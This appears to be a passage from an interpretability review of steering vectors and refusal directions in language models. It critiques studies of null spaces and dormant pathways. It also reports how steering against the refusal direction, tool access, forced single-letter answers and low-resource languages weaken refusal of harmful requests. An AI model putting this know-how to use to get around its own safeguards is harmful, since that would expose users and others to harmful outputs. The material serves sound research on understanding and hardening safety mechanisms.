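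In a real model, the null space is mostly approximate. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and only d columns, so its shape does not guarantee a null space. The final RMSNorm creates one exact null direction for a given prompt, because small changes along the final activation do not affect its output, but this direction varies from prompt to prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 8 and found no subspace where changes leave all later components unaffected. Models do have many directions with small singular values. Pushes along these directions have little effect, but the effect grows with the size of the push.

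The non-identifiability paper collected activations from 200 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, counted the directions along which they varied appreciably (57 to 139, depending on the model and layer), and treated the rest as null, without measuring J. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would count at least 90% of either model's stream as null regardless of what later layers do. Pushing the stream along a direction in which activations do not vary can also have a large effect. The paper acknowledges that it did not verify that the two kinds of null space coincide.

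The paper's main experiment steered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, using a difference-in-means vector v. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one to v changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. However, v was not rescaled to length one, so if it was much longer than that, the addition barely changed it.

A further test used perpendicular vectors as long as v, and these did move the logits. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them a further 40.9. Across both models and all five traits, this further movement was 0.54 to 1.05 times the movement from v, whereas a null vector would have produced none.

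The paper points out that 40.9 is less than 57.8, the distance between the logits under v and under a random vector of the same length. We would expect this even without a null space. If v moves the logits by 43.7 and the random vector moves them by about 40.9 in a perpendicular direction, the two results are 59.9 apart by Pythagoras' theorem.

Better evidence comes from comparing the difference in means with the first principal component. Their cosine ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the trait much.

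### Large interventions and removal

Adding v and adding v + n can have different effects when the intervention is large. Suppose a later neuron adds max(0, x − 10) to the score in the two-dimensional example, and the stream starts at (0, 0). At strength 1, v and v + n both raise the score by 3. At strength 3, v raises it by 9, but v + n moves the stream to (15, −9), where the neuron adds another 5, so the score rises by 14.

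At extreme strengths, the two vectors almost always give different outputs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as α grows without limit in a pre-norm transformer, the logits approach W norm(v), where W is the unembedding. Normalisation keeps the outputs of the attention and MLP branches bounded, while the skip path carries the growing αv to the end. In this limit, the prompt no longer affects the logits, and v and v + n give different logits unless W maps norm(v) and norm(v + n) to the same values. The experiments in the non-identifiability paper used strengths only up to 3.

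Vectors that have the same effect on the score when added can also have different effects when ablated. If the stream is at (2, 1), the score in the original example is 10. Ablating (1, 0) lowers the score by 6, but ablating (5, −3) lowers it by only 0.6, because most of what this removes lies along n, which does not affect the score.

The algebra shows that small additions cannot identify a unique vector, but the experiments provide little evidence about how different two equivalent vectors can be in practice.

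### Activating a dormant pathway

A direction can also control a behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues studied patching along a direction, which gives one activation the component that another activation has along v:

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Their toy network turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which is x. The first coordinate varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if changed. The third normally determines the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The patch does this without changing the third coordinate, because it uses the difference between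 the inputs in the disconnected coordinate to change the dormant one.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In one task, a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model needs to predict "Mary", and it uses the order of the names to do this. The researchers used gradient descent to find a direction for name order in the hidden activations of one MLP. The MLP maps these 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so a subspace with at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions has no effect on the MLP's output. They found another direction for name order in the residual stream.

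The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means having no effect on the queries of the three attention heads that mainly use name order.

| Location | Patch along direction | Disconnected part left out | Replace whole activation |
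|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation did not reproduce the effect. The researchers could find an even more effective direction after giving the MLP random weights, so finding such a direction is poor evidence about what the MLP learned in training. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of those heads' attention to the two names, so the direction that controlled the behaviour was close to the one to which the heads' attention was most sensitive.

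### The reply and what remains

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Leaving out its disconnected part gives (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

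This calculation uses a shortened vector, but Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one. When the remaining vector is rescaled to length one, it is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the output becomes 5 again. However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same remaining vector, so it also passes the test. The toy network cannot show whether the test works, because only one direction in it affects the output.

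Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can also fall by about half without changing the prediction, as when the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" and consider these effects facts about how networks represent information.

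Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the low rate of changed predictions in their original paper. They argued that several components often share a task, so three components with effects of this size could reliably change the prediction. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the model normally uses the MLP direction.

The underlying problem is that interventions can create activations that the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that patches along differences in means, learned subspaces and sparse autoencoders all do this. They call such a change harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. For a function ψ and a set of activations X, they define the harmless changes as every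 v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

This definition also covers large changes, unlike the null space of a Jacobian. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a hidden pathway is harmful depends on the claim being made. It undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but not a claim that adding the vector changes the output.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions use hidden pathways by planting such pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Liu and Chen then used gradient descent to find residual-stream directions that changed the model's choice between "he" and "she". When a planted pathway could push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions relied mainly on it. Working in the residual stream, as Makelov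 and colleagues recommend, is therefore not a complete safeguard. Measuring distance from natural activations did not expose the misleading interventions either, since on this task they were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including differences in means, depended on MLP neurons operating outside their normal range. The figure rose to about 30% for subject–verb agreement in Qwen when the search excluded both the direction found by an ordinary search and the main directions of variance.

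The check caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases where neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual. It also did not cover pathways through attention. Liu and Chen's results suggest that the problem is uncommon for directions computed as differences in means on simple grammatical tasks. Nobody has run the same kind of check for refusal or toxicity. Directions found by gradient descent, such as those in refusal cones, seem more prone to the problem.

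### Tests for a control direction

A vector can also change behaviour by disrupting the model generally or by changing something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Random vectors of the same length help rule out general disruption, but they are a weak test because they mostly point in directions where activations vary little. Differences in means between unrelated sets of text, such as recipes and sports reports, are a stronger test because they lie along directions that the model uses. If they also cause refusals, the effect may not be specific to the refusal vector.

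The test prompts should differ in wording and topic from those used to find the vector. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour normally depends on it. If adding the vector causes refusals but removing its direction does not prevent them, the model may have another mechanism for refusing, or the vector may have activated one that the model does not normally use.

Side effects should be measured at the same strength as the benefit, because some are almost unavoidable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for a simplified, perfectly trained model that a small push of strength α raises the average prediction loss in proportion to α², with no linear term because training has already minimised the loss. In their experiments on real language models, the loss also rose whether α was positive or negative.

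Testing several strengths matters because a token's probability may not keep rising as steering gets stronger. In the same simplified model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αm_z), where m_z measures how strongly the vector promotes that token, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose tokens A and B both express the behaviour and C does not, with m_A = 2, m_B = 1 and m_C = 0.

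| Strength | A | B | C | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of the behaviour rises steadily, but B rises and then falls as A takes over. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed both patterns in real models, although some curves for whole concepts were less regular. At high strengths, the score can rise even when the text is useless. In Galeone and colleagues' experiments, pushing too hard made Gemma write "Paris" over and over. An effect that appears gradually, at strengths comparable to natural differences between activations, is better evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

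The table compares four of the main results. A dash marks a test without a clear result.

| Direction | New prompts | Added | Removed | Random or unrelated directions | Side effects | Several strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Arditi and colleagues | passed | passed | passed | removing random ones had no effect in two Qwen3 models | lower TruthfulQA score | – |
| Toxic subspace, Duan and colleagues | passed | – | passed | passed | higher perplexity | – |
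| Output format, Galeone and colleagues | passed | passed | – | passed | answers stayed correct | passed |
| Invented facts (rotated), Galeone and colleagues | passed | passed | – | – | one wrong refusal in 55 | two tested, stronger effect at the higher |

The evidence that the model depends on the direction is best for refusal, because both adding and removing the direction worked in 13 models. The format direction has the best evidence of specificity, but only for a simple choice between two tokens in a small model. The vector for invented facts led to almost no wrong refusals, so it is unlikely to disrupt the model generally, though it might make the model more cautious about anything unfamiliar. A useful next test for refusal would be to add difference-in-means vectors between harmless topics, matched to the refusal direction in length and range of strengths, and count how often the model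 refuses.

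## Does a direction found in one setting hold in others?

Researchers usually find a direction using one kind of prompt in one language, then test it on more prompts of the same kind. But models also call tools, write out their reasoning before they answer, and reply in other formats and languages, and further training changes their weights. A direction may stop working in a new setting for one of three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

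Suppose that in conversation, harmful requests raise coordinate 1 of the stream from 0 to 4, and the model refuses whenever coordinate 1 exceeds 2. In a new setting, the direction (1, 0) could fail because:

- it has moved, so that harmful requests now raise coordinate 2, and later layers read coordinate 2;
- later layers no longer use it, so that harmful requests still raise coordinate 1 to 4, but the model ignores this or refuses only above 5;
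- something else decides, so that coordinate 1 still counts towards refusal, but another input, such as text the model has already written, outweighs it.

| Failure | Old direction detects harm | Adding the old direction | What would restore control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | no | no effect | a direction computed in the new setting |
| No longer used | yes | little or no effect | a larger push, if only the threshold has risen |
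| Decided elsewhere | possibly | some effect, often too little | changing the other input |

Real cases can combine these. For instance, a direction may move partway and keep part of its effect.

### Variation between individual prompts

A vector can fail even on prompts much like those used to compute it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this prompt by prompt. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector and added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each prompt, they recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the other answer. The slope of this score against the strength is the prompt's steerability. Slopes varied widely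 within every dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect (a negative slope) on almost half of the prompts.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Suppose steering raises the score for the behaviour by 0.5 and also raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by 1. The slope is then 1.5 when "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour, and −0.5 when "B" is. The average slope of 0.5 looks like modest success, although steering has the opposite of its intended effect on half of the prompts. Tan and colleagues found such biases even though they had balanced the labels in the data used to compute the vectors. In many datasets, however, the labels left most of the variation unexplained.

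They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions tended to be easy to steer with them, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

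Later work has confirmed the problem and linked it to the data. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering backfired on 3% to 50% of prompts, depending on the dataset. It worked best where the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in much the same direction as their average. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a signal-to-noise ratio,

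SNR = ‖r‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

where r is the difference in means, and each trace adds up the variances of all coordinates within one set. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Some of the correlation may be built in. If r keeps its original length, as it does in Tan and colleagues' method, a longer r raises both the ratio and the slope.

In synthetic data, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also tracked how close r came to the true direction, and Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that this is why it predicts steerability. But in large datasets, sampling error is unlikely to explain the link. With n pairs, the expected cosine between r and the true difference is about 1/√(1 + 1/(n × SNR)), so even an SNR of 0.01 gives a cosine of 0.91 with 500 pairs. A low SNR more probably indicates that the behaviour has no single direction in that dataset or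 that r contains confounds, and more data would not fix either problem.

Azizi and colleagues attribute backfiring to the small part of a steering vector that lies in directions of strong curvature, but removing that part barely changed their next-token measurements. Tan and colleagues found backfiring in next-token scores, so curvature probably does not explain most of it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists further possibilities. The strength that steering needs may vary from prompt to prompt, in which case a different strength would make the vector work. Or the behaviour's direction may itself change with the context, and then no strength would work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) addresses the problem of strength and tries to predict, from the model's internal states and before the full response is written, whether a steering attempt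 will succeed.

### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied how this affects the refusal direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed a difference in means at the end of the instruction, before any reasoning, and steered against refusal on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. Across conditions, they varied the reasoning that came before the answer.

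| Reasoning before the answer | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | yes | 39% |
| None | yes | 70% |
| New, written under steering | yes | 94% |
| New, written under steering | no | 48% |

In the first condition, the researchers held the original reasoning fixed, so steering could change only the answer. A direction computed at the end of the reasoning did little better there, at 43%, so finding the direction too early does not explain the weak effect. In the last condition, they gave the unsteered model the reasoning it had written under steering.

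The first and last rows separate two ways that steering affects the answer. It changes the residual stream while the model writes its answer, and it changes the reasoning text that the model reads before answering. The two effects, 39% and 48%, add up to 87%, close to the 94% for both together. The refusal direction therefore still has an effect in a reasoning model, but about half of the decision depends on the written reasoning.

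Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude from the 70% figure that the original reasoning actively rebuilds the refusal signal. The experiment does not fully support this, because they do not report how often the model refuses without reasoning or steering. Part of the 70% may come from removing a step the model had been trained to take. A simpler explanation also fits the 39%. If the original reasoning includes the conclusion that the request is harmful and the model should decline, an answer that follows from it will be a refusal.

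The study covers one model, and its results depend on a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of the refusals, so this common method would have been much less accurate here than for models that answer directly.

### Tool calls

Models refuse fewer harmful requests when they can act through tools than they do in conversation. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same requests in both settings. For each setting, they computed a harm direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last position before the reply.

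| Model | Cosine between settings | AUROC of conversation direction: conversation / tools | Refusals, %: conversation / tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.943 / 0.896 | 97 / 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.944 / 0.913 | 97 / 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.947 / 0.809 | 94 / 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.26 | 0.937 / 0.894 | 89 / 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.930 / 0.867 | 73 / 45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.25 | 0.911 / 0.825 | 94 / 78 |
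| Gemma-4-31B | 0.22 | 0.917 / 0.879 | 95 / 67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 0.811 / 0.758 | 100 / 79 |

Directions computed twice within the same setting had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99, so sampling error does not explain the low values in the second column. The harm direction changes substantially in the new setting, but the original direction still detects harm there. This is possible because projecting activations onto a direction with a cosine of 0.22 to the new difference in means preserves 22% of the gap between the two averages, which is enough for good detection if activations vary little along that direction.

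The size of the change in direction does not predict how much refusals fall. In Qwen3-32B, the two directions were fairly similar, but refusals fell by 67 percentage points. In Gemma-4-12B, the directions were much less similar, and refusals fell by only 16 points. Much of the drop in refusals must therefore arise after the model has represented the harm.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by comparing requests with the same component along the harm direction, with tools and in conversation. With tools, models refused only when that component was high, whereas in conversation most of them refused across nearly the whole range. The difference was largest for the requests that looked least harmful. They conclude that the model still represents harm when it has tools, but refuses only at a higher level of it. On this account, the direction persists and later layers use it differently.

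This comparison relies on the doubtful assumption that a given component along the harm direction indicates the same amount of harm in both settings. Adding tools to the prompt shifted activations along the harm direction about as much as along random directions. If the shift added 2 to every request's component, a request at 3 with tools would correspond to one at 1 in conversation, and the threshold would appear to have risen by 2 even if the model's rule were unchanged. Subtracting each setting's average component would remove a uniform shift. This problem doesn't affect the finding that refusals fell, because both settings used the same requests.

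Different neurons also contribute to the harm direction in the two settings. The contributions of late MLP neurons were reproducible within a setting, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 in all models except gpt-oss-20b. Between settings, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, replacing neurons' activations with their averages on harmless requests weakened a setting's harm signal more when the neurons were from that setting than when they were from the other.

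### Answers limited to a single letter

An even smaller change of format can stop the refusal direction from operating. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared open questions from a test of hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice versions that asked for only a letter. They computed the refusal direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts.

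At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions had a cosine of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Removing the direction left the probabilities of the answer letters essentially unchanged, so the model was choosing its answer without relying on it. Most of the drop in cosine came from the instruction to reply with a letter, not from the list of options. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but the difference in cosines was much smaller.

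Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. Their evidence comes from removing the output of ten attention heads that write the answer letters. This lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of "I", which begins most of Llama's refusals, from under 0.01 to 0.05. Removing other heads from the same layers had little effect.

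The rise could happen without any change in the refusal mechanism. Relative to the correct letter, "I" became about eight times as likely, which would happen if the letters' logits fell by 2.1 and the logit of "I" stayed the same. Removing heads selected for raising the letters' logits should lower those logits. The heads lie in roughly the last quarter of the network, so they cannot have caused the low cosine at layer 11. Something earlier, presumably how the model processes the instruction, must keep the activations from aligning with the refusal direction.

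### Languages

The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from a model's role-playing states to its default state as a helpful assistant, found by subtracting the average activation over roles from the average default activation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed it separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They translated instructions for 30 roles and a set of 50 questions, and kept only the responses in which a judge found the model fully in character.

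The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Sampling error explains little of the low Swahili value. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the errors in all the runs are independent, dividing 0.378 by the square root of the product of these two values corrects for sampling error, which raises it only to 0.41.

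Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one (rank correlation 0.77). The mean cosine with the English axis was 0.85 for the best-represented languages and 0.58 for the least. The trend also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.62 despite its abundant text. Part of the trend could come from poorer translations or a less reliable judge in languages with little text. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and the judge rated 82% of responses as fully in character in the best-represented languages but 38% in the least. The trend remained, however, when Yoo and colleagues used all the responses.

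The axes still appear to represent something similar. The Jacobian lens gave "recommendations" or "policies" as the leading word for 26 of them. The English axis also worked for steering in nine languages, on role-play prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Pushing the model towards the assistant reduced the share of harmful answers from 51% to 23%. A language's own axis did better than the English one by 1.8 percentage points at the one steering strength where the difference was statistically significant. When pushing away from the assistant, the language's own axis had a larger effect by 2.1 points on average, a sizeable part of a total effect of around 7 points.

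Thresholds transferred across languages less well than the direction did. One safety method raises the component along the axis whenever it falls below a threshold set from English text. The model's default state was above that threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the method would interfere with ordinary answers in those languages.

The evidence on whether refusal directions carry over between languages is mixed. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, but *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages (both cited by Yoo and colleagues). These results are compatible if refusal directions, like the assistant axis, diverge most in languages with little training text.

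### Training checkpoints

Alignment training could create a direction for harm or connect an existing one to refusal. Maruyama and Pace looked for evidence in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. At 39 checkpoints, they computed the differences in mean activations at layer 15 between harmless prompts and seven categories of harmful ones.

Detection accuracy was misleading because the harmful and harmless prompts used different words. AUROC was very high even at the start of training, when the weights were still random. Rewriting the test prompts with new vocabulary lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but it stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained model fell to around chance only when the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones, and AUROC on these matched prompts then rose over training.

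The direction changed in phases. Cosine similarities between checkpoints were high within each phase (early pretraining, late pretraining and post-training) but lower between phases. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and persisted in the finished model. Directions for all the categories changed at the same points, and so did the average activation on harmless prompts. This suggests a general reorganisation of the residual stream rather than new learning about harm.

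Directions from the finished model also detected harmful prompts at earlier checkpoints, from about 80,000 steps into pretraining. Maruyama and Pace take this to suggest that post-training did not create the directions from scratch. The evidence is weak, though, because they used the original test prompts, on which word choice alone is enough to score highly.

Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made the text incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from 100,000 steps onwards raised refusals modestly, although the model had not yet learned to refuse when they formed. Directions from after post-training had a much stronger effect. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only a little, as expected if harm is only one cause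 of refusal.

This pattern suggests that post-training reuses an existing representation of harm, connecting it to refusal and changing its direction in the process. A control would make the evidence more convincing, such as a direction from the same checkpoints that separates two harmless topics. For refusal itself, the evidence suggests that post-training creates a new direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found no working refusal direction in the base version of a smaller OLMo 2 model, but found one after supervised fine-tuning that was closely aligned with the final direction.

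*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about political censorship. Yi, a Chinese model, represents whether a prompt is politically sensitive but does not censor its answers, so a model can have the representation without the behaviour. The paper also argues that the direction for political sensitivity is specific to each model, because the directions from Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B had a cosine of 0.004. That comparison is uninformative because the coordinates of each model's residual stream are arbitrary. Even directions for the same concept would normally have a cosine near zero unless one first found a map between the two spaces.

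A direction that causes refusal at one stage of training can still cause it after further training, though often with a weaker effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified several refusal directions at different stages of a training procedure and added each of them to the final model. In each of three models, four to six of the directions reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80%, but only two or three reduced it to below 10%.
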